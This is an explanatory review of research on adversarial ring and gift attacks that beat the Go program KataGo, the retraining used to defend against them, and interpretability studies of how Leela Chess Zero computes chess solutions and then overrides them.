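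### Which explanations survive

The transformer's losses show that the failure doesn't require convolution. Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely remaining cause. An agent that only plays copies of itself may never explore certain kinds of position, and so may settle on a way of judging groups that fails on rings.

But another experiment suggests that self-play isn't necessary either. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human amateurs. (This Wu is not KataGo's developer.) One network was fully convolutional, and the other was a hybrid with three transformer blocks out of ten. Each network then played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring.

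| Network | Type | Training games | Losses to ring attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo | Convolutional | Self-play | 97.3% against the original adversary |
| Tseng and colleagues | Transformer | Self-play | 2.5% against the original adversary, 78% against the retrained one |
| Ju and colleagues | Convolutional | Human games | 70.4% against the original adversary, starting with a ring |
| Ju and colleagues | Hybrid | Human games | 23.9% against the original adversary, starting with a ring |

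The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the matches used different amounts of search and different starting positions. The human-trained networks were also much weaker than KataGo, so they may have lost some games through ordinary mistakes. Still, a convolutional network trained without self-play seems to misjudge cyclic groups much as KataGo does.

These networks probably all saw very few large rings during training, since such rings are rare in both human games and self-play. Scarce data is therefore the best-supported part of Wu's explanation. After KataGo's developers began using ring positions to start a few tenths of a percent of its training games, its forecasts for many such positions changed dramatically within two months.

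The hybrid's better results suggest that a network's design affects how badly it fails. They don't show that the hybrid is safe, because the adversary had not trained against it. The pure transformer also looked fairly safe until an adversary trained against it.

Wu's account of how KataGo counts liberties could still be right, because the transformer experiment shows only that a network can misjudge rings without passing information between neighbouring points. Before the experiment, Wu had said that a transformer "could go either way". A reply in the same thread offers, as a guess without direct evidence, a version of the hypothesis that doesn't depend on convolution. The simplest code for exploring a network of connected points often keeps no record of the points already visited, so it works on trees but fails on loops. Any learning system that favours simple rules could make the same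 mistake if the mistake rarely mattered in its training data.

### The ownership output

KataGo's ownership head could help locate the error. It forecasts the owner of each point, so it could show whether KataGo predicts that the ring will survive. The value head gives a single number for the whole position, so it can't show which group KataGo has misjudged.

Searches in December 2026 found no published account of what KataGo's ownership head predicts for a doomed ring. It probably assigns the ring to the wrong player, because a win forecast of over 99% would make little sense if the head predicted that KataGo would lose the largest group on the board. Anyone with a copy of KataGo could check this.

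The closest evidence comes from Ju and colleagues, whose two networks, one convolutional and one hybrid, have a similar head. The head scores each point from −1 (White) to 1 (Black). In one of the adversary's games against KataGo, the convolutional network assigned a doomed black ring to Black, while the hybrid correctly assigned it to White.

Over all 24 games, the average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. If these averages cover only the stones in the rings, as their size suggests, a head that always predicted the wrong player with full confidence would score 4, and a head that always output 0, favouring neither player, would score 1. The hybrid therefore did no better on average than a head that always output 0. But this average can hide large differences between games, since the hybrid would also score about 1.07 if it were exactly right on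 73% of the stones and completely wrong on the rest.

The same two networks differed on ladders. The researchers froze each network and trained a new head to predict whether the defender escapes. The head was right in 59.2% of test positions for the convolutional network and 80.0% for the hybrid. This suggests that the transformer blocks help with long-range patterns in general, not only with rings.

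The information behind KataGo's ownership head may matter for play, even though the head itself does not choose moves. In a comment on Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu describes a small network trained only to predict the next move in human games. Some of its activations resembled a map of who would own each part of the board. Such a map seems useful for choosing moves, so an error in it could affect the policy head too.

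### What a "missing concept" could mean

Tseng and colleagues write that the best Go agents "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)" that human amateurs easily learn. Their evidence is that the agents lose to ring attacks even after training on examples. They did not probe the agents' activations for rings, and bad play alone does not prove that a concept is missing. The claim also seems to conflict with the activation study, in which two channels responded when the researchers broke a ring, but whether it does depends on what exactly the agents fail to represent.

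The network might have no concept of a ring at all, and the response of M4 and K15 does not rule this out. In the worked example, the rule contains nothing that recognises rings, yet closing the chain raises the estimate from four to eight and beyond. A channel that carried this estimate would respond strongly to an intact ring without representing its shape. Similarly, a probe trained only on boards where closing the ring also changed the network's estimate could be detecting the estimate rather than the ring.

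Alternatively, the network might detect rings but wrongly evaluate them as safe. Large rings are often alive in ordinary games, so this would be a reasonable shortcut. A probe for rings could then score very well even though the network still loses to the attack. Wang's team also saw KataGo misjudge a ring with one stone missing. The network may treat the gap as closed because the owner can still fill it, whereas a detector for exact rings would not.

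A third possibility, and Wu's view, is that the faulty concept is a more general one, such as liberties or safety. The network's version of that concept would be accurate for nearly all groups but rely on a rule that fails on loops. Fixing this may not require a separate concept of a ring, since counting each liberty once gives the right answer even if the player never notices that the group is a ring.

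These possibilities lead to different predictions. Suppose researchers trained a probe to predict liberty counts for ordinary groups with at least four liberties, then applied it to large rings. If Wu is right, the probe's estimates should be too high, and the error should grow with the ring's true number of liberties. If the network has only learned that rings are safe, the estimates could be accurate even though KataGo misjudges the group. In that case, removing the network's signal for rings should correct its forecast for dead rings and leave its judgment of ordinary groups mostly unchanged. If there is no such signal, a probe for rings should fail on boards where the ring is intact but the network's evaluation is the same as it would be without the ring.

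Searches in December 2026 found no study published in 2025 or 2026 that ran these tests or traced the error through KataGo's layers. In the thread where Wu explained the hypothesis, Du said that a group of researchers had studied a problem related to liberty counting but had made little progress. Du still thought it was probably not that hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works.

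## Retraining KataGo against cyclic attacks

Retraining KataGo on cyclic groups tests whether a network learns a general concept or only the examples it is trained on. A person who has lost one ring to this attack can usually defend the next, whatever its size or position. If KataGo learns the same concept, it should also defend rings unlike those in its training. Otherwise, an attacker should be able to win again by changing the details.

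### Training on hand-made positions

KataGo starts about 14% of its training games from custom positions that self-play rarely reaches, such as a notoriously complicated opening pattern. In December 2022, the developers added handwritten positions resembling the original adversary's attack and started 0.08% of training games from them. KataGo then played out these games against itself as usual. Go players later found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged. As the developers added positions with these rings, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

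This stopped the original adversary. Wang and colleagues had it play 400 games against a retrained network with 1,600 visits per move, and it lost all of them. KataGo had probably learned more than the exact positions it had trained on, since the adversary's games would rarely have repeated them. But Wang's team then trained the adversary further, and the new version won 47% of its games against a KataGo network from May 2023 with 4,096 visits, even though KataGo had by then been training on rings for five months.

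### New rings against newer networks

In a study released in 2024 and published at AAAI in 2025, Tseng and colleagues attacked two KataGo networks. The strongest network from December 2023 had trained on ring-shaped groups for about 12 months, and a stronger one from May 2024 had trained on them for about 17 months.

One adversary started as a copy of the one that had won 47%. Over several months, the researchers kept updating its opponent to KataGo's latest network, so they called it the continuous adversary. It learned to build nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game. The researchers suspect it had to specialise because KataGo's training had left fewer weaknesses to exploit.

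In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training, and the attack almost stopped working. Tseng's team then trained another adversary from the same starting point against the May 2024 network. They called it the big adversary because its oblong rings are larger.

| Adversary | KataGo network | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained by Wang's team | May 2023 | 47% | – |
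| Continuous | December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| Continuous | May 2024 | 3% | – |
| Big | December 2023 | – | 35% |
| Big | May 2024 | 75% | 56% |

The big adversary's 35% win rate against the December 2023 network may be the most informative result. The big adversary had never trained against any KataGo network from around that time, yet at 65,536 visits it won more often than the continuous adversary, whose last training opponent was a slightly earlier network from the same month. So the December 2023 network was already vulnerable to these larger rings, and the training that nearly eliminated the continuous attack did not fix this weakness. A network that had learned to judge rings in general should have resisted both attacks.

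The big adversary also took little compute to train. Training it from its starting point took the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 processor, compared with about 41,500 days for the KataGo network it beat. Its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped training it.

Kellin Pelrine reproduced both attacks without a computer's help, according to the project page *Positional adversarial training*. He failed more than 20 times with the continuous adversary's attack before beating the December 2023 network at 512 visits. He failed only twice with the big adversary's attack before winning at 4,096 visits.

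The first of these wins suggests that KataGo had learned something about the danger. At move 277, Pelrine threatened to cut off some stones attached to KataGo's ring. Connecting them would have doomed the whole ring, and KataGo played elsewhere. After Pelrine captured the stones, KataGo could still have saved the ring by capturing part of the group inside it, but it played elsewhere again and lost the ring.

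### The gift attack

Tseng's team also looked for weaknesses that don't involve rings. They took an early version of the original adversary, from before building rings became its strategy, and trained it against the December 2023 network. It learned what they call the gift attack and won 91% of its games against KataGo playing with 512 visits, well above the number KataGo needs to be superhuman. Training the adversary took 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

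The attack depends on the superko rule, which prevents endless games by forbidding a move that recreates an earlier position. Under the version used here, positional superko, two positions are the same if their stones are arranged identically, regardless of whose turn it is.

A simple example uses three points in a row, numbered 1 to 3. KataGo plays White and has a stone on point 2. Black stones occupy all the other points next to points 1 and 2, and white stones occupy those next to point 3.

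| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Empty | White | Empty |
| White plays point 1 (the gift) | White | White | Empty |
| Black plays point 3 and captures two stones | Empty | Empty | Black |
| White retakes at point 2 (forbidden) | Empty | White | Empty |

The last row is the same as the first, so the superko rule forbids White's recapture. Black can then play point 2 to make an eye at point 1. If White had played point 3 at the start, its stone would have been connected and Black would have had no eye there. Even without the superko rule, White would have gained nothing, because the recapture only restores the starting position.

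In a real game, the extra eye can bring a large dead group back to life. In one sample game on the project page, KataGo began offering gifts at move 206, when they were still harmless. At move 344, a gift let the adversary rescue an entire group at the top of the board. KataGo still seemed ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366, which decided the game.

KataGo's input marks moves that the superko rule forbids, but the recapture becomes illegal only after KataGo has given the stones away. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the project's summary of this work, Wu reports that the network's forecasts for these positions don't change with the version of the superko rule. Similar shapes are fairly common in ordinary games, where the moves usually come in a different order and the rule doesn't matter. Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralises from these harmless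 cases.

Search corrects this mistake more easily than the mistakes about rings, because the consequences appear within two or three moves. Pelrine reproduced the gift attack against KataGo at one visit per move, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. Training on examples also worked well. After Wu added positions from the attack to the training data, the gift adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues do not report training a new gift adversary against that network, so other versions of the attack might still work.

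### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Each defence dealt with the attacks KataGo had trained on, so a longer series of attacks and defences might eventually leave nothing to exploit. Tseng's team tried this with the 2022 network that the original adversary had beaten. Each of the nine rounds had two steps:

1. Train KataGo against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until its win rate stops improving.
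2. Freeze the new KataGo and train the adversary against it, until the adversary wins most games or the compute budget for the round runs out.

In the first step, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary, a far larger share than in its official training, and the rest against itself. The researchers kept the self-play games to preserve its ordinary skill. In preliminary tests, KataGo often became much weaker when self-play made up 80% or less of the training data.

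KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it could still beat the earlier ones. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries were very weak players apart from their one trick. It also remained vulnerable when it used very little search.

The adversaries kept finding new variations of the ring attack. In the first round, the adversary put a small living group inside the ring and encouraged KataGo to give the ring an eye. In the second, it made the inside group very large. In rounds four to six, it built a small group on the edge of its own territory and let KataGo cut the group off. The final adversary put a diamond of four stones in the middle. Tseng and colleagues think a human who knew how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all.

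The final adversary won 59% of its games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had trained only against opponents using 512 visits or fewer. Training the adversary, including all its earlier versions, took 26% as much compute as training the final KataGo.

The defence had looked more successful in rounds five, six and eight, when the adversary did poorly once KataGo had 16 or more visits. But the final adversary could beat those versions of KataGo too, even at 4,096 visits. The earlier adversaries had probably got stuck on poor strategies, so their failures were not good evidence that KataGo had become robust.

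The researchers also trained a new adversary that had never played the versions of KataGo from the first eight rounds. It started from the same early network as the gift adversary but learned to build rings. It won 81% of its games against the final KataGo at 512 visits, using less than 5% as much compute. They named it the atari adversary because it leaves many of its own stones where KataGo could capture them immediately.

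The adversary's trap uses a normally strong shape called a bamboo joint, which is two pairs of stones separated by two empty points. If the opponent fills one of these points, the owner fills the other and stays connected. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring containing several such joints, surrounds the ring, and then threatens to split one of them. KataGo connects the joint, but doing so fills one of the ring's last liberties. In a game on the project page *Iterated adversarial training*, KataGo connected two joints at moves 218 and 220. It made the fatal mistake at move 222, and the adversary captured the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing some stones the adversary had left in atari.

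At 4,096 visits, the atari adversary won 4% of its games. The win rate of a second new adversary, which opens by passing several times, fell from 91% at 512 visits to 5% at 4,096. Extra search therefore defends well against these two attacks. The network may still misjudge the rings, however, because search can find the saving move even when the network's first judgment is wrong. The final adversary won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, so other rings can defeat much deeper search.

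The atari adversary might exceed 4% with more training. Its progress had stalled when training ended, but the original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred V100 days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against strong search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that they can't predict how much more training the atari adversary would need, or whether more would help at all.

The nine rounds of retraining made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the original network beat the final one in 66% of games. The researchers estimate the final network's rating at 5,017, about 107 points lower than the original's but still far above any human's.

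The defence took the equivalent of 282 V100 days over the nine rounds, and the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Fixing a known weakness therefore took much less compute than finding one. But the defender has to find an attack before training against it, and so needs compute for both, while an attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defender has missed.

### Partial learning or a patch for each variant

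On a favourable reading, KataGo has learned part of the concept, so attackers have to work harder. None of the later attacks on retrained networks matched the original adversary's 97% win rate at 4,096 visits. At 65,536 visits, the best of them won 56% of games, whereas the original adversary won 72% even at 10 million visits.

The attacks that work at high visit counts have also come to require more compute, if we include the training of every earlier version. The original adversary took 2,223 V100 days, the big adversary 3,671 and the final adversary of the nine rounds 7,337. The summary *Beyond the Board* also describes the new attacks as harder to find than those on an undefended KataGo. But an attacker who already had the earlier adversary would have needed only the last 293 V100 days of training to get the big one.

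In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but still considers the underlying problem unsolved. People can often understand the idea after a few examples, whereas the network seems to need examples of many different combinations.

The number of combinations is very large. In the comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu lists some of the ways in which fights over rings differ:

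- the size of the ring, and whether its stones connect solidly or loosely
- whether it has a large eye, a small eye or none
- whether the group inside is alive, dead or undecided
- how many liberties each group has, and whether the opponent must make preparatory moves before filling them
- whether the ring is racing to capture another group, trying to make eyes, or both
- whether there is another ring inside the first

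Even ten yes-or-no features would allow up to 1,024 kinds of ring, before counting where the ring sits on the board. Ordinary fights between groups vary just as much, but they are common in self-play and rings are rare, so the network has large gaps in its experience of them. Wu expects an adversary to find one or two of these gaps more or less by chance and exploit them without discovering the others, so he puts little weight on which kind of ring a particular adversary builds.

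It also means that an adversary's win rate doesn't measure the share of rings KataGo evaluates incorrectly. KataGo could evaluate 99% of rings correctly and still lose most of its games to an opponent that keeps building one of the remaining 1%. Tseng's results are therefore compatible with Wu's statement that most of the old errors are gone.

The less favourable reading is that KataGo has learned a separate patch for each variant. The big adversary's success against the December 2023 network supports this, and so do the nine rounds, in which changes that hardly matter to a human repeatedly turned a losing attack into a winning one. The rings that beat KataGo are not hard cases, so the losses don't fit the explanation that it has the right concept but makes mistakes in complicated fights, which are often hard even for professionals. In several of these attacks, including the final adversary's,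 KataGo could simply have captured the group inside the ring, which had few liberties and no way to escape.

Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if no person of ordinary skill could take over at any point in a game and consistently get a substantially better result. None of the retrained networks meets this standard, so none robustly understands cyclic groups. They seem to have learned more than a list of positions, because the original adversary lost every game in new positions. What they learned applies to rings similar to the examples, but not reliably to others that a human would treat the same way.

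These matches don't show what changed inside the network. If Wu's hypothesis about counting liberties is right, training may have corrected the count for some kinds of ring and left the faulty rule in place for others. Or it may have taught the network to recognise certain dangerous shapes without changing how it counts. Either change would make KataGo resist familiar attacks but lose to new ones.

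Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks with less compute, so that KataGo could train against many more of them. They also suggest training it against a varied population of opponents, which might discover rings without human help. Finally, KataGo could keep learning while an attacker trains against it, since all the attacks here relied on a victim that stayed fixed.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has changed a great deal since these tests. It had just begun to release larger, stronger networks in May 2024, the same month as the network that was tested. Tseng's team did not attack the larger networks because doing so would have required extra programming.

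KataGo version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official version to support transformer networks. According to the training notes on KataGo's website, these networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The main training run began using transformers for self-play in late August, and its highest-rated network is now a transformer. According to an update from 15 September, the new networks are probably weaker than they should be because of problems in training, so the developers expect further gains.

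The notes don't mention cyclic groups, and web searches in December 2026 found no published test of the new transformers against cyclic attacks. Their ratings don't show whether they can resist these attacks, because the ratings come from games between KataGo networks, which are unlikely to set such traps. Switching to a transformer isn't enough to make them safe either, since the one Tseng's team built was vulnerable. But that transformer was much weaker and had no special training on cyclic groups, whereas the new networks belong to the run that introduced such training. They may well be harder to beat than any network tested so far.

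In August 2026, the Chinese professional Ke Jie remarked that a player could beat top programs by playing absurdly. His remark doesn't establish that any current program has the weakness. Wang and colleagues also found, using simple programmed strategies, that absurd play is not enough by itself. A convincing test would be to train a new adversary against one of the 2026 transformers and measure its win rate at high visit counts.

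## Solutions that Leela Chess Zero computes and does not play

KataGo loses to ring attacks because its network misjudges the ring. A network can also fail by computing the right move in its middle layers and then outputting a different one, as researchers have documented in Leela Chess Zero (Lc0). Almost all of their results concern the network without search, which plays the move its policy head gives the highest probability. Without search, the network is strong, with a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, but not superhuman.

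### Future moves inside the network

The AlphaZero probes for mate threats had suggested that a chess network looks at least one move ahead before any search begins. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) tested whether Lc0 looks further ahead. The network studied was a 15-layer transformer trained to imitate the searches of an earlier Lc0 network. It keeps 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, and its policy head scores a move from the final activations on just two squares, where the piece starts and where it lands. The researchers guessed that information about a future move would also be stored on that move's squares.

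The puzzle set comes from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line. It excludes puzzles that a smaller Lc0 network could solve, since simple rules might be enough for those, and puzzles that the main network got wrong. About 22,500 remain. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the "third move" of the line, because these studies count each player's turn as one move.

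The first test used activation patching, the method Du applied to ladders in Leela Zero. The researchers made an altered copy of each puzzle, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the main network no longer favoured the solution. They chose changes that hardly affected the smaller network, to avoid detecting simple rules that both networks share. They then patched the activations for one square in one layer at a time and measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

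At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive square in each puzzle, other than the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. So in the example, the choice of the knight move depends on information stored at h4, where no piece will land until two moves later.

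The second test followed this information between squares. A transformer moves information with attention heads. Each head gives every pair of squares a weight that controls how much information flows from one to the other, for a total of 4,096 weights across the 64 squares. In head 12 of layer 12 (L12H12), the largest weight often carried information from the target square of the third move to that of the first. The researchers set this weight to zero, a method called ablation. The log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Removing all the head's other 4,095 weights had a much smaller effect.

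Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the researchers stopped the heads for the piece making that move from carrying information away from the move's target square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. The network therefore seems to work out what the piece could do after it arrives.

The third test was a probe for the third move's target square. It gives each square y the score

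s(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁) + c,

where h_y stands for the activations on square y, h₁ for those on the first move's target square, U and V are learned tables of weights, and c is a constant. The square with the highest score is the prediction. The probe was right in 92% of puzzles after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

Patching and ablation show that the network causally uses information about the future move, which the AlphaZero probes could not show. But the puzzles are not typical chess positions. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply goes to the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern.

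### Longer lines and alternatives

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted puzzles by which moves share a target square and extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle. The seventh was much harder to decode and appears close to the network's limit.

The look-ahead also depends on the kind of position. Head L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player just moved to, especially if checkmate follows. Head L12H17 is more active in lines that do not end in mate. When the first three moves go to three different squares, patching any single head has little effect.

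Jenner and colleagues had tested only one line per puzzle. Cruz also collected 609 positions with two good lines, to which the network gave roughly equal probability. Patching the third move's target square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. This suggests that the network can evaluate two continuations at once.

The LessWrong post *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* rejects the conclusion that the network has learned an algorithm or a form of reasoning. Cruz acknowledges that the tests cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. For the failures described next, whether the process produces the right move matters more than what we call it.

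### Reading a move from every layer

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that the network solves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, revised 2026) examines what happens inside the same network when it fails.

The researchers used the logit lens, which shows what move the network would choose if it stopped at a given layer. To read layer 8, for example, they left out everything that later layers would add and passed the result to the policy head. Lc0 rescales its activations after each addition, so they kept the later rescaling steps to put the activations into the form the policy head expects. Unlike a probe, the logit lens has no weights to fit, so it cannot learn the solution from the puzzles.

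The researchers number the layers from 0, so layer 13 is the second to last. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose from 609 after layer 0 to 1,117 after layer 11, then jumped to 1,356 after layer 12, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. The readings are therefore meaningful, but most of the middle layers play at the level of weak amateurs. Early layers tend to capture pieces, and some later ones tend to give check.

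### Forgotten puzzles

A forgotten puzzle is one where the correct first move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of them among difficult Lichess puzzles. They counted only puzzles where the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, to exclude lines that the network does not follow at all. For comparison, they collected 23,601 solved puzzles using similar difficulty filters.

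In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two turns by capturing on f1 with the queen. Every other move loses. The network retreats the queen to c8 instead:

| Layer | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen to c8 (loses) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 66.5% | 0.0% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The correct move is a check in 76.9% of forgotten puzzles and a capture in 77.9%, and 87.3% of the winning lines involve a sacrifice. In 68.3% of cases, the network chooses a quiet move instead. The filters probably inflate the share of sacrifices, since a smaller network tends to miss them. But in an unfiltered set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

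In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head estimates a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the policy head's top-ranked move. In the example, the estimates are 99.8% after the capture on f1 and 0.3% after the retreat.

This comparison requires making each move and running the network again on the new position. In the original position, the value head also rates the position too low, giving an average winning chance of 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. After the correct move, the average rises to 75.6%. The value head can therefore recognise the solution once it is on the board, but this alone doesn't show that the network had found it beforehand.

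### Was the solution computed or guessed?

A layer that favours captures in general will sometimes favour the correct one by chance. In the example, the winning move already ranks first after layer 0, before the network could have computed much. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles to find out whether look-ahead contributes to the forgotten solutions.

The effects were similar to those in solved puzzles but somewhat smaller. Patching showed that the third move's target square mattered in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles usable for this test. Removing the single L12H12 weight lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In the example, removing it cut the winning move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the 5.8% that had remained depended largely on look-ahead.

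The probe for the third move reached 79% accuracy on forgotten puzzles and 90% on solved ones. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap probably reflects harder positions. The probe needed the square where the correct first move lands as an input, because the network chooses a different move. Its success therefore shows that the network encodes how the winning line continues, but not that the network has selected that line.

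A stricter test used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. Removing the L12H12 weight displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, while removing all the head's other weights did so in 9.8%. Also removing the corresponding weight in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a similar control.

These figures are lower bounds, because the information can also travel by other routes. They are good evidence that look-ahead produces many of the forgotten solutions. For the other puzzles, the network may have computed the solution by another route, or a middle layer may have favoured the right move for a simpler reason. It therefore seems too strong to say that the network calculated the answer in all 8,648 puzzles.

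The solution usually disappears in the last step of the last layer. This layer first moves information between squares with its attention heads and then processes each square separately. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the attention step, so the per-square step must remove it.

### Steering the network away from safe moves

Because the network so often replaces a sacrifice with a quiet move, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers have a learned preference for safety. They first measured what each layer's move choices tend to do to a position. For a concept c, the preference of layer k is

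Σ πₖ(m) [c(s after m) − c(s)],

where πₖ(m) is the probability that layer k gives to move m in position s. The concepts came from Stockfish 8, as in the AlphaZero study. Four of them concern safety: the safety of each side's king and the threats each side is making. In 10,000 positions from computer games, early and middle layers leaned towards attack. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect their own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

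To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, the researchers used steering, which pushes the activations along a concept's direction, much as Schut and colleagues did with strategic themes in AlphaZero. They replaced the activations h on every square with

h′ = h + α · r · v,

where v is a direction of length 1, r is the average size of the activations at that layer, and α controls the strength and sign of the push. For each concept, v is the direction that most increases the full network's preference for it. The researchers calculated these directions from ordinary games, not from puzzles.

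The best setting, a push of strength α = −0.5 at layer 13, made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which the researchers had used to choose the setting. On the unfiltered set, they chose the strength using half the puzzles and tested it on the other half, where the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Pushes in random directions did much worse, so arbitrary disturbance of the network does not explain the effect.

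Over the whole unfiltered set, steering made the network solve 519 more puzzles but fail 129 that it had previously solved. Bold moves work more often in puzzles than in ordinary positions, so the net gain doesn't show that the steered network would play better chess in general.

Steering also solves puzzles that no layer of the network had solved. In the unfiltered set, it solved 34.4% of these, compared with 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles. Together with the total gain, these rates imply that it solved about 240 puzzles that no layer had solved and about 280 forgotten ones. Some of the improvement must therefore come from a general push towards forcing moves, which happen to be right in many puzzles.

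Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the safety concepts merely distinguish captures, checks and sacrifices from other moves. Concepts that distinguished these moves better did tend to be better for steering. But all the safety concepts except the safety of the network's own king, three of the four, worked better than this relationship predicts, so it doesn't explain the whole effect.

Steering as early as layer 2 worked almost as well as the best late setting. In the puzzles it recovered, the correct move's probability stayed close to normal through the middle layers, and about three-quarters of the gain in log odds appeared in the final layer. This suggests that early steering mostly weakens the late override and does not help the network find a better solution.

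A preference for safe moves is probably a major cause of forgetting, but nobody has identified the computation that produces it. The researchers found forgotten puzzles in four other Lc0 networks, but they ran the steering and look-ahead tests on only one network.

### What training would have asked for

Lc0's policy head is trained to imitate a search, so if the search preferred the quiet moves, the network would be behaving as trained. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every puzzle with the settings used to generate the network's training data.

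On forgotten puzzles, the search gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits and made it the top choice in 99.4% of cases. Training the network to match these visits would therefore have pushed it strongly towards the solution if these positions had come up, but they most likely never did. In 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, the output of layer 13 was closer to the search's distribution of visits than the final output was.

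The last layer generally improves play. It adds about 600 rating points, and on solved puzzles layer 13 was closer to the target than the last layer in only 7.3% of cases. Its failures seem to come from applying a usually correct preference to positions where that preference is wrong. KataGo's evaluation of large rings as safe may have a similar origin, since it too was rarely wrong in training.

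### What search repairs

Lc0 normally plays with search, which repairs nearly all of these mistakes. The researchers gave the engine different limits on the number of positions it could examine, roughly the same as visits. They also tested a version that took its move probabilities from layer 13:

| Search limit | Forgotten puzzles solved, normal network | Forgotten puzzles solved, layer 13 probabilities |
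| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The normal network solves none of them at a limit of 1, because that amounts to playing without search. The last layer's override therefore increases the search needed to find the solution, but rarely by much.

Search works so well here for two reasons. The policy head still gives the correct move a median probability of 15.9%, so the search soon tries it. The value head then usually rates the new position as good, so the search visits it more often.

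The few exceptions look more like KataGo's failure. In 49 forgotten puzzles, the search that generates training targets did not rank the correct move first, although Stockfish confirmed that the move wins. In most of these, the value head rated the position after the correct move as losing, so the search mostly abandoned the winning line.

### A checkmate with a probability of 28.8%

The failure can occur even when checkmate is one move away. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a position in which White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4, a newer and stronger Lc0 network, gives this move a probability of 28.8%. It gives a pawn capture on g7 35.8% and another queen capture 26.1%.

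The researchers replaced each part of the network with an approximation built from many small components, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. They tested whether each feature's activity matched a simple chess rule. One feature, for instance, responded only to the player's own pawns. They then removed or strengthened individual features and recorded how the move probabilities changed.

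BT4 uses the facts that make the move checkmate. A white bishop on d3 protects the queen when it lands on h7, and three features carry this information from d3 to h7. Blocking that flow lowered the probability of the mate from 28.8% to 23.4%. Another feature marks the squares that Black's rook defends, which do not include h7. Copying that feature's signal onto h7, as if the rook defended it, lowered the probability to 9.3%.

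White's own pawn on g2 kept the probability of the mate low, although it has no obvious connection with the mate. When the researchers removed the pawn, the probability rose to 91.7%. When they left the pawn in place but removed the feature that detects it, the probability rose to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to defensive considerations around the pawn, which makes it less responsive to an immediate win.

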